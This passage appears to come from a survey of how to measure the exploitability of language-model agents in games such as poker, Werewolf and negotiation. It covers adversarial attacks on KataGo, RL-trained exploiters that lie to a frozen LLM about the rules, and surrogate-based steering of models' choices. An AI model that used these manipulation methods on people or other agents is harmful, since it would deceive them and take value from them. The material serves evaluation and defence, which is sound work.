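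Gemma-4-E4B used its cards more sensibly, betting most often with the king and least often with the jack in every language. But it also bet with the queen, from 41.6% of the time in Malay to 63.3% in Hebrew. An equilibrium player never does this, because a jack will fold and a king will call.

A model's explanation of its strategy can't replace the table, because the model may not play the way it describes. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that language models lose to traditional poker algorithms and have a "knowing–doing" gap, meaning their moves differ from their reasoning. They then built an agent that consults an equilibrium solver, which improved its play. That agent's exploitability depends largely on the solver and on how reliably the agent follows it.

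*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures the gap between how well models play and how well they could play using the information in their activations. Three open models played repeated 2×2 games against an opponent with fixed habits. Linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activations, then estimated the opponent's action probabilities. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered 34.4% of the distance between random and ideal play, and the information in its activations was enough to close 96.2% of the remaining distance.

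This experiment measures how well a model exploits an opponent, not how exploitable the model is. But a model that has the relevant information and still picks the wrong move is likely to have habits that an opponent can use. In *Beyond Reasoning*, for example, models playing Liar's Poker made bids that closely tracked their hands, giving the next player information about them. Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between having the information and acting on it largely closed in games with two moves, although it reopened in games with three.

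### Measures that don't use a best response

Some studies summarise a language model's play with a quantal response model, which assumes a player chooses better moves more often but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of a move a is proportional to exp(λU(a)), where U(a) is the move's average payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and when λ is large it nearly always picks the best move. If one of two moves pays 1 point more, a player with λ = 1 chooses it 73% of the time.

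The size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If we count them in hundredths of a point instead of points, behaviour that gave λ = 1 gives λ = 0.01. λ is also a poor measure of exploitability. When both players mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors, all moves earn the same, so this unexploitable strategy fits every value of λ, including λ = 0, the value for random play.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted the quantal response parameter λ to several models in their bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number and sets a threshold for challenging the other player's claim. For each model, a single fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as every quantal response and equilibrium strategy they tested.

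Another approach is to compare a model's play with an equilibrium, which researchers can compute very precisely for small games. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a network to adapt to its opponents, uses a solution to Leduc poker with an exploitability below one millionth. But a game can have several very different equilibria. In Kuhn poker, a first player who always checks the king can be unexploitable, and so can one who always bets it. A model can therefore play very differently from the equilibrium it is compared with and still be unexploitable.

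The listed solution can also be wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally compared their models with a target bluffing rate of 34% for players with low numbers, which they had derived from payoffs that didn't match those in the game's code. When they solved the game as programmed, the rate was two thirds, and the old target strategy was exploitable for about 1.05 points per round. NashConv avoids this problem because it is computed only from the payoffs in the code and the players' strategies.

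### Wording, order and earlier hands

A table describes the agent under only one prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game to GPT-4o-mini in three ways. With low numbers, it bluffed 8% of the time after a description in terms of claims and challenges, 67% after a formal description and 65% after a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% under all three. The descriptions weren't perfectly equivalent, since only the first used the word "bluff" and the other two showed the range of legal claims every round. Whatever caused the difference, an exploitability figure for GPT-4o-mini under one description may be badly wrong under another.

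The order and labels of the moves also affect which one a model picks. Foster's models favoured the first option, but those in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* favoured the option labelled A, even when it wasn't listed first. Researchers therefore need to vary both order and labels.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the opponent knows the order. If it doesn't, they should average the tables for the different orders and compute the best response to the averaged table. If it does, they should compute the exploitability for each order separately and then average the results.

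A bigger problem is that the method treats every hand as a fresh start, while many agents keep a record of previous hands in their prompts. From one player's point of view, a hand of Kuhn poker can go in 24 ways, counting the cards that player sees. After five hands there are 24^5, or about 8 million, possible records, and each could change how the agent plays. Researchers can avoid this by clearing the agent's memory between hands, but the result then applies only to an agent whose memory is also cleared in normal use.

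A model may also know a famous game's solution from its training data, and changing the payoffs is a good way to test for this. In ordinary Kuhn poker, a balanced first player bluffs with the jack a third as often as it bets the king. If the bet is two chips instead of one, the ratio should be a half. A model that has only memorized the textbook strategy would keep bluffing at the old rate, and its exploitability would rise. Nie and colleagues ran a similar check on their trained models by shuffling the rows and columns of each grid. The scores changed by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that these models weren't relying on the position of the moves.

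### From small games to free text

Rudolph and colleagues doubt that results in games like Leduc poker carry over even to larger games with fixed moves. A player can do well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few hundred recurring situations, but in a large game it has to make reasonable decisions in a huge number of situations it has never seen. Chat adds far more new situations than a larger board or deck does, so low exploitability in Leduc is weak evidence about an agent that negotiates in writing.

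A high exploitability is more informative than a low one. Researchers can repeat the measurement with the prompt that the agent uses when chat is on, against an opponent who sends no messages and ignores the agent's. The agent must still write its own messages, since these may affect its later moves. The result is a lower bound on exploitability in the free-text game, so a high value shows that the agent is exploitable without any search for clever messages. An agent with a low value may still fold its king when the opponent writes that folding is the only legal move.

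## Grouping utterances into strategic intents

Free text allows far too many messages for an exact calculation, but most messages in a game do one of a few things, such as making an offer, accusing someone or dodging a question. Researchers can therefore group messages by strategic intent, meaning what a message does regardless of its wording, and treat each intent as a single move. They solve the resulting smaller game, called the abstract game, and then turn the chosen moves back into text.

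Poker programmers have long used this kind of grouping. The competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested grouped similar hands together, considered only a few bet sizes and solved the resulting smaller game. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as the most similar size it had considered.

### Dialogue acts

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to haggling over second-hand goods. In its agent, a parser turned each incoming message into a dialogue act, which is an intent plus any details it needs, so "I am willing to pay $15" became propose(price=15). A manager chose the next act based on the sequence so far. A generator then found a sentence with that intent in a database of human negotiations and filled in the price. The agent used fewer than ten intents, including asking a question, making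 a counter-offer and insisting on the previous offer.

The parser used keywords and simple rules. It treated a new price as a counter-offer, so "I'd never pay $200" would match the rule for an offer of $200. It labelled messages that matched no rule "unknown".

Separating strategy from wording kept the agent's language from degrading during reinforcement learning. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for good prices and let it choose its own words, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. The version that chose dialogue acts kept using varied human sentences. People who negotiated with the agents rated this version 2.8 out of 5 for human-like behaviour, compared with 1.7 for the one that chose its own words.

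But the act-based agent had also learned to insist on its target price. In training, this exploited a weakness in its partner, a model that imitated human negotiators and often gave in after a few turns. Real people got annoyed, and only 22% of its conversations with them ended in a deal, though it got its full target price in those. If we count each failure as −1, as in training, it averaged 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 per conversation. A simpler agent, which imitated people's intents and split the difference on price, averaged about −0.08.

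### Instructions as moves

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) ran a standard game solver on conversations between two language models. A move in their games is an instruction in the model's prompt. When the models trade fruit, the instruction sets the tone: calm, assertive, submissive or "any", which leaves the choice to the model. In debates it sets the style of argument, and in meeting scheduling it names the day to propose. The model then writes a message, which the solver treats as a random event, like the deal of a card. Another language model reads the finished conversation and assigns the payoffs.

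The solver's strategies had an average NashConv of 0.024 in debates, 0.010 in scheduling and 0.009 in fruit trading. These values are small compared with the 0.106, 0.037 and 0.038 that a player gained by switching to the strategies from no instruction. But NashConv here counts only what a player could gain by switching to another instruction on the list. For fruit trading, Gemp and colleagues also extended the list by having a language model suggest new tones, scoring each one against the current equilibrium and adding the best. Over three rounds this added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". "Submissive" had been the most common tone in the first equilibrium, but assertive, angry and enthusiastic tones replaced it. The equilibrium therefore depended on which tones were on the list.

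The models also followed the instructions unreliably. Gemp and colleagues had a model read each fruit-trading message and guess which of three tones the instruction had asked for. It was right for 69% of the calm messages, 58% of the assertive ones and 17% of the submissive ones, where random guessing would score 33%. Some of these errors may come from the guessing model rather than the one writing the messages. The errors don't invalidate the solver's calculation, because the payoffs came from messages the model wrote under each instruction. But a higher payoff under the submissive instruction isn't enough to conclude that a submissive tone earns more.

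Errors in the payoffs are more serious, because the solver's strategy and its NashConv both depend on them. In tests with known answers, the scoring model gave the wrong sign in 12% of scheduling cases and 2% of fruit trades. The experiments used PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### Latent Space Policy Optimization

Xu and colleagues' method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), derives the list of intents from a model's own statements. They test it on seven-player Werewolf, in which two werewolves, who know each other, play against a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer finds out whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day every survivor makes one statement, then the group votes to eliminate someone. The village wins by eliminating both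 werewolves, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the survivors. Votes and night actions already come from short lists, so only the statements need grouping.

One round of the method has five steps:

1. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, plays 1,000 games against itself. Each time it has to speak, it writes three statements with different strategies, and the program picks one at random.
2. An embedding model converts every statement into a list of 1,536 numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar lists.
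3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into k clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle. In the first round, k is 3 for the werewolves and 2 for every other role.
4. A solver works out a strategy for each role in the abstract game, where a player picks a cluster instead of a statement.
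5. The solver's results rank the three candidate statements from each turn in step 1. The researchers then fine-tune Llama with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred statement in a pair more likely relative to the other.

The next round repeats these steps with the fine-tuned model and one more cluster per role. In the first round, the werewolves' clusters amounted to posing as a villager, claiming to be the Seer or the Doctor, and accidentally revealing their role. By the third round, the accidental reveals had disappeared, and the new clusters included inventing Seer results and defending the other werewolf. The finished agent is the fine-tuned model, which reads and writes ordinary text without using the clusters or the solver.

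### How the solver ranks statements

The solver in step 4 uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The counterfactual regret of a move is how much more a player would have earned by making that move at an information state than by following its current strategy there. CFR weights this difference by how likely chance and the other players were to lead to that state, assuming the player itself was trying to reach it. It adds up the differences over all iterations so far:

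R_T(I, a) = Σ_t [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)]

Here v_t(I, a) is the weighted payoff of move a at information state I in iteration t, and v_t(I) is the weighted payoff of the current strategy. In the next iteration, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret and drops moves whose regret is negative.

Suppose a werewolf picks its three clusters equally often. Posing as a villager is worth 1 point, claiming to be the Seer 2, and confessing −3. The current strategy averages 0 points, so the regrets are 1, 2 and −3. In the next iteration, the werewolf poses as a villager a third of the time, claims to be the Seer two thirds of the time and never confesses.

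Werewolf has too many information states for a table of regrets, so Xu and colleagues use Deep CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes this method as playing through parts of the game, storing the regrets found there and training a neural network to predict the rest. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) presents Deep CFR as a way to avoid grouping situations by hand. Xu and colleagues still need clusters because the players' moves are text too.

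CFR's average strategy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Werewolf has seven players, and its rewards don't add up to a constant, because each winner gets 300 points, each loser gets −300, and the two sides differ in size. CFR may still find a good strategy for Werewolf, but its average strategy isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

Xu and colleagues write that fine-tuning should prefer statements with lower regret, which contradicts their own formulas. In both the main text and the appendix, a move that earns more has higher regret, and the appendix's rule for choosing moves favours high regret. *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) follows the same convention, defining the quantity as the regret "for not playing" a move. Higher regret is therefore better, and preferring lower regret would train the werewolf in the example above to confess.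 The sentence is probably a mistake, because the agents improved, and reversed preferences should have made them worse.

### Results in Werewolf

Xu and colleagues had each agent play 100 games on each side against the third-round LSPO agent.

| Agent | Wins as werewolves | Wins as the village |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for reasoning before each move | 58% | 16% |
| Prompt also asks for the opponents' perspective | 60% | 16% |
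| Learned policy picks from 13 fixed intents | 66% | 21% |
| Learned policy picks from an untrained model's suggestions | 69% | 25% |
| LSPO, first round | 54% | 18% |
| LSPO, second round | 63% | 23% |
| LSPO, third round | 73% | 27% |

With 100 games, a win rate has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the third-round agent's lead over the next best could be due to chance. The first-round agent did no better as a werewolf than the agents that used only prompts. The improvement over the three rounds is clearer, and two more rounds brought the win rates to 76% and 30%.

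The researchers also removed fine-tuning and the solver, one at a time, from the first-round agent. Without fine-tuning, the agent used the solver's strategy to pick a cluster and imitated example statements from it, and its win rates fell from 54% and 18% to 47% and 15%. When GPT-3.5 supplied the preferences instead of the solver, the rates fell to 38% and 12%. Both parts seem to help, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

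The starting number of clusters affected the werewolf's win rate only briefly. In a four-player version, a werewolf that started with one cluster, which gave the solver no choice to make, won 13% of games after the first round. Werewolves that started with two or three clusters won 22% and 23%. By the third round, all three won about 25%.

These results are little evidence of how exploitable the agent is. None of the four rival agents beat the third-round LSPO agent more often than a copy of that agent did, but nobody had trained them to beat it. The levelling off after five rounds shows only that new clusters had stopped helping much against this one opponent.

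### Why low exploitability in the abstract game doesn't carry over

Xu and colleagues measured exploitability in rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, where each of five moves beats two others and loses to two. The equilibrium is to play each move a fifth of the time, and the third-round agent learned it once its list covered all five moves. An agent that only knows rock, paper and scissors, and plays them equally often, has an exploitability of 0 in the three-move game. But Spock beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, so in the full game an opponent who always plays Spock gains an average of 1/3 per game.

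The gap can be much larger in poker. One program Lisý and Bowling tested distinguished every hand but considered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Against an opponent with the same four options, its exploitability was 0.09 big blinds per hand. An opponent that could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds of betting won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

In a free-text game, an opponent can send a message that fits none of the listed intents, such as a fake moderator announcement in Werewolf. LSPO's clusters come from statements the model made while playing itself, so they may not include anything similar. K-means would still assign the announcement to the nearest cluster, however poor the fit, because it has no equivalent of He and colleagues' "unknown" label.

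An opponent doesn't even need a new kind of message if two wordings of the same one get different replies. Suppose a language agent is selling an item worth $100 to both sides. A sale at $80 moves $20 from the seller to the buyer, and the game's value is 0 because the seller can refuse. The buyer has two ways to offer $80, and the researchers put both into one cluster:

| Buyer's message | Share of $80 offers in self-play | How often the agent accepts | Buyer's average gain |
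|---|---|---|---|
| "I can pay $80." | 90% | 5% | $1 |
| "I can pay $80, but I have to buy today." | 10% | 45% | $9 |
| Whole cluster | 100% | 9% | $1.80 |

In the abstract game, the buyer can only choose "offer $80", so the agent appears to lose at most $1.80 per negotiation to this offer. A real buyer can always use the second wording and gain $9. Splitting the cluster in two would fix this case, but other wordings may gain the buyer even more.

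One of LSPO's clusters combined claims to be the Seer with claims to be the Doctor, although the real Seer has a reason to contradict only the first. By the third round, LSPO sorted the Seer's own statements into four clusters, too few to separate accusations against six different players, although the vote depends on who the Seer accuses.

The agent's own wording can also reveal information that the clusters leave out, because opponents read the actual words. If a werewolf tends to write longer denials than a real villager, an opponent can tell them apart even when the abstract game treats their denials as the same move.

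Fine-tuning on preference pairs can introduce a further gap, because the pairs record only which of two statements is better. A good bluffing strategy also depends on how often the agent makes each statement.

A finer abstraction can make a strategy more exploitable. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, solved Leduc poker with different groupings of the cards and measured the first player's exploitability in the full game. When the solver treated jacks and queens as the same card for both players, exploitability was 0.27 small bets per hand. When it did so only for the second player, exploitability rose to 0.35. The solver had tailored the first player's more detailed strategy to an opponent who can't tell a jack from a queen, which left it more exploitable by an opponent who can.

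Solving the abstract game more precisely has a similar risk. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) ran CFR on an abstract version of Texas hold'em. The strategy's exploitability kept falling in the abstract game but began to rise in the real game.

### Testing an abstraction

It is hard to choose the right list of moves in advance because researchers can't easily tell which actions belong in an abstraction without solving the full game, and they can't solve the full game without an abstraction (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*). They can still test a list after choosing it.

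A quick test is to send the agent several messages from one cluster in the same situation and compare its replies. Fifty replies to each wording would easily be enough to detect the difference between 5% and 45% in the example above. Researchers can also check the translation back into text, as Gemp and colleagues did with tones.

Another option is to simplify only the agent's side of the game. Waugh and colleagues proved that when the opponent can use every move and all its information, refining the agent's abstraction never makes its equilibrium strategy more exploitable. In Leduc, a first player that could not tell jacks from queens had an exploitability of 0.07 when solved against an unrestricted opponent, compared with 0.27 when the opponent could not tell them apart either. Johanson and colleagues made this practical for Texas hold'em by having the opponent compute best responses in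 parts of the game as needed. For a language agent, the equivalent would be to let the agent choose among clusters while its training opponent writes unrestricted text. Nobody can compute that opponent's best response exactly, so the guarantee would no longer hold, but the agent would still face messages that its clusters don't cover.

The most direct test is to attack the finished agent in free text. Researchers keep the whole system fixed, including the part that writes the messages, and check whether an opponent gains more than the agent's exploitability in the abstract game. A larger gain shows that the abstraction has left out something important, but a smaller one proves little, because a limited search can miss the best attack. For example, when Lisý and Bowling limited their search to the four options that their poker program considered, the search lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although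 a true best response with the same options would have won 0.09.

If an attack succeeds, researchers can add the message to the list as a new move and solve the game again. They then need to attack the new agent, since the longer list may have made it more exploitable somewhere else.

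## Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that can find unanticipated weaknesses in a finished free-text agent. They freeze the target's weights, prompt and parser, and let the opponent, called the exploiter, play against the target thousands of times. The exploiter's only reward is its own payoff.

### The target as part of the environment

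When two agents learn at the same time, each one's best move changes as the other learns. Freezing the target removes this difficulty because the probability of each reply to the exploiter's message then depends only on the game so far. The result is in effect a one-player game, and Timbers and colleagues point out that its optimal strategy is a best response to the target. The target can still react during a game, for example by refusing an offer after a lie, but the exploiter can learn to expect that.

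The exploiter's strategy q_θ depends on its network's weights, θ. In a zero-sum game, training looks for the weights that push the target's average payoff as low as possible:

min_θ u(p, q_θ)

Researchers measure exploitability as v − u(p, q_θ) in new games played after training ends. In games where the exploiter's gain doesn't equal the target's loss, the exploiter maximises its own payoff, and researchers need to report both sides' results.

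Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models against a frozen agent. Their method resembles that of Dilkes and colleagues, which reinforces the text from games with above-average rewards. The exploiter plays several copies of the same game against the target, with the same hidden cards, and each copy's score is its payoff minus the average payoff of the others.

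Suppose the exploiter plays four copies of a game and earns 20, 20, 20 and 60 points. Each game's score is its points minus the average of the other three, so the last game scores 60 − 20 = 40 and each of the others scores 20 − 33.3 = −13.3. The copies share the same cards because a lucky deal could otherwise make a useless message look effective. When Piche and colleagues left out the comparison between copies in a related training run, learning stalled close to the starting model.

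### Poker, Diplomacy and Liar's Poker

Researchers developed trained exploiters in games with a fixed set of moves. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter also searches before each move. It estimates the probability of each hand the target could hold, samples one and plays the game forward in simulation, using the target's strategy to choose the target's moves. A neural network estimates the outcome from the point where the simulation stops. After many simulations, the exploiter chooses a move, favouring those the search explored most, and the results train the network.

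The researchers tested the method on players whose exact exploitability was known. The random player of limit hold'em, with a NashConv of 8.80 big blinds, lost 7.96 to the trained exploiters and 5.69 to a simpler search built for poker. The method did worst against a no-limit player that always raises, but still won at least 77% of what a best response would. A low score against an unknown target is hard to trust unless the method has found known weaknesses in other players. The tests take a lot of computing power, since each experiment used roughly 128 specialised chips to play games.

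Diplomacy has too many moves to search this way, because its seven players move all their armies at once, with between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations per turn. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) studies the version without messages. Its method, Sampled Best Response, draws a small set of candidate moves from a policy, such as one that imitates human players. It tries each candidate against the same few samples of the other players' moves, uses a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions, and plays the best candidate. It looks only one turn ahead.

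They measured exploitability by having one such exploiter play against six copies of the target. Seven equal players would each win about 14% of the time, but the strongest exploiters won 48%. Training made the agents harder for a weaker exploiter to beat, one that used only a few samples and didn't have the target's networks. The strongest exploiter's score barely changed, so the weaker exploiter's falling score would have been misleading on its own.

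The exploiters in *Beyond Reasoning* (November 2025) are much simpler. Each is a deep Q-network, which predicts the payoff of every legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, plays a three-player game, so the researchers trained one exploiter for each seat, for a million steps each, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two seats. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would win 2 units per round.

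The seat made no material difference. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so the network's size probably wasn't the limit, although longer training or more exploration might still have found a better strategy. In the two-player game, an exploiter won $12 per 100 hands from Solly, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, lost $9 per 100 hands to Solly. A small network trained against Solly therefore did better against it than a much more capable general model.

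A deep Q-network has to predict a payoff for each possible move, which is feasible when the moves are bids but not when they are sentences. So exploiters that write text usually learn by a method like that of Piche and colleagues.

### The attacks on KataGo

The most thorough series of attacks is on KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The exploiters searched before each move, using the network to predict KataGo's replies.

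Their first exploiter beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing moves directly from its network. Training the exploiter took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the exploiter then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead under the computer scoring rules.

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while passing might still affect the result. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained again, this time against the patched program and with 14% of KataGo's compute, and got an exploiter that uses a completely different trick. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beat the unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo searched far ahead:

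| Positions KataGo searched per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The smallest of these searches makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and the largest takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. In typical losses, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

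The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for this kind of cycle because it distinguishes an exploit from better play in general. The same check works for language agents. An exploiter that beats the target but does badly against ordinary opponents has probably found a weakness specific to the target.

People could copy the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it from the exploiter's recorded games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* cites a Financial Times report that he won 14 of 15 games. Other players have since used the attack on several other top programs. The trained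 exploiter won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs, probably because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old exploiter hardly ever won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and the exploiter won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

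Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the latest KataGo. In the other, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns. All of the defended programs lost often to new exploiters, even with a large search:

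| Defended program | New exploiter's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and the final KataGo beat nearly all of the earlier exploiters. But it still couldn't recognise rings in general, which a human beginner can quickly learn to do. An exploiter could beat KataGo again just by changing the ring's size or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program rarely explores such positions when its opponent has the same strength and habits.

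The defences did make attacks harder. One new exploiter was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that this network is more robust than a conventional one of similar size but still vulnerable to ring positions.

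*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, still lists this weakness among KataGo's known flaws. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's training site announced a very strong large network in April 2026. Testing the 2026 network only against the old exploiters would be misleading, because the earlier defended networks also beat the exploiters they had trained against. Researchers would have to train a new exploiter against it.

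### Where training starts and how it fails

Wang, Gleave and colleagues started their exploiter from random weights. They had ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and they also wanted the exploiter to find weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. However, an untrained exploiter loses practically every game against KataGo, so the reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, a problem called sparse reward.

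Researchers training an exploiter against the Go program KataGo also taught the exploiter's network to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, which it could learn from lost games. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger version or a deeper search whenever the exploiter won often enough. Against a language agent, researchers could begin with a smaller model from the same family, or with the target's reasoning turned down.

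The starting point also affects which weakness training finds. Tseng and colleagues usually started from the finished ring exploiter and got new kinds of ring. When they started from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings, training against the December 2023 network produced a different exploit, in which KataGo gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier board positions. This exploiter won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The repetition rule rarely matters in ordinary play, so self-play gives a program little practice with it.

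Researchers start the exploiter from a trained language model, because one with random weights would write gibberish. If that model was trained to be polite and honest, it may rarely threaten or lie at first. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the exploiter occasionally tries, so training may miss these tactics. Starting from several different models would reduce this risk.

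An exploiter's training can also get stuck at a local optimum, a mediocre strategy that small changes don't improve. In the nine-round experiment, the KataGo versions from rounds five, six and eight seemed relatively robust because the exploiters trained against them won few games. But the exploiter from round nine beat all three. The earlier exploiters had won few games because their training got stuck.

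Stopping too soon causes the same error. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle with a frozen copy of the same model in the role of seller. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $100 and the seller's cost is $60, a buyer who pays $70 earns (100 − 70)/40 = 0.75. The buyer earns 0 if they fail to agree and −1 for offering more than the budget.

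For the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with lower and lower offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal, and its reward levelled off. It then learned to back up low offers with persuasion and make concessions, and its share of the savings kept recovering up to round 60. Anyone who stopped training at round 20 would have underestimated how much a buyer could get from this seller.

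Liu and colleagues wanted to train a good negotiator, not measure the seller's worst case. Their software therefore intercepted any reply that broke the seller's cost limit, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes. Researchers measuring exploitability should keep a check like this only if the seller will also have it in normal use. The trained buyer did well against stronger sellers that it hadn't trained against, so at least part of what it learned was general bargaining skill.

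### Language models as targets

Piche and colleagues provide the clearest test against a frozen language model in a free-text game. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then secretly requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests.

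The best plan for both players is to reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values them more. Over many rounds, each would average 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The exploiter was Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model. It did poorly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. These results are averages over three runs.

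Part of the exploiter's success came from lying about the rules. In some conversations it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, but it wrote that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The payoffs show how costly that can be:

| What the players ask for | Exploiter (scissors) | Target (rock) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter asks for 0, target for 10 | 0 | 100 |
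| Both ask for 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Exploiter asks for 10, target for 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the target fully believes the lie, the exploiter scores only 5 points more than if both players asked for everything, while the target loses 50. Measuring only the exploiter's reward would therefore greatly understate the harm.

A few lines of code that work out which hand wins would stop this particular lie. The proper test of that fix, as with KataGo's passing, would be to train a new exploiter against the patched agent.

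Piche and colleagues found a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano, again at low reasoning effort, but they could do only one run because their access to the model was limited. One success is enough to show a weakness, but a single run gives little evidence of how reliably the training works. They also trained an exploiter against their own agent, which they had made with a method called Advantage Alignment. The exploiter learned to cooperate and gained no advantage, though another exploiter might have found one.

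GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and GPT-OSS-120B at low effort don't show what a strong model can do when it reasons at length. The frozen seller in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study was also a mid-sized model, and their buyer met stronger sellers only after training. These experiments therefore don't measure how much a trained exploiter could gain from the strongest language agents. A model that reasons longer would probably catch a false claim about scissors and rock, but the KataGo results suggest that stronger agents may still have such blind spots.

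### Training against a surrogate

Training requires many replies from the target. A run of 100 steps with 256 games per step and ten replies per game would take 256,000 replies, which is slow and expensive if the target is a large commercial model. Researchers can instead train the exploiter against a surrogate, a cheaper model that imitates the target's choices. Timbers and colleagues suggest this for any target that is slow to query or returns only its moves.

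Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the idea to four language models:

1. They recorded each model's choices in 100 to 200 runs of a simple task.
2. They trained a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict the model's next choice.
3. They trained a deep Q-network to steer this surrogate towards a chosen goal.
4. They used the deep Q-network on the real model. The surrogate followed along, updating its summary with the real model's choices, and the exploiter used that summary to decide what to do.

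In one task, the model chose between two planets 100 times, looking for gold. The exploiter decided when each planet would pay out and tried to make the model choose Planet X. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each planet, so it couldn't make Planet X pay out more often.

| Model | Chose Planet X without the exploiter | Chose Planet X with the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
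| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

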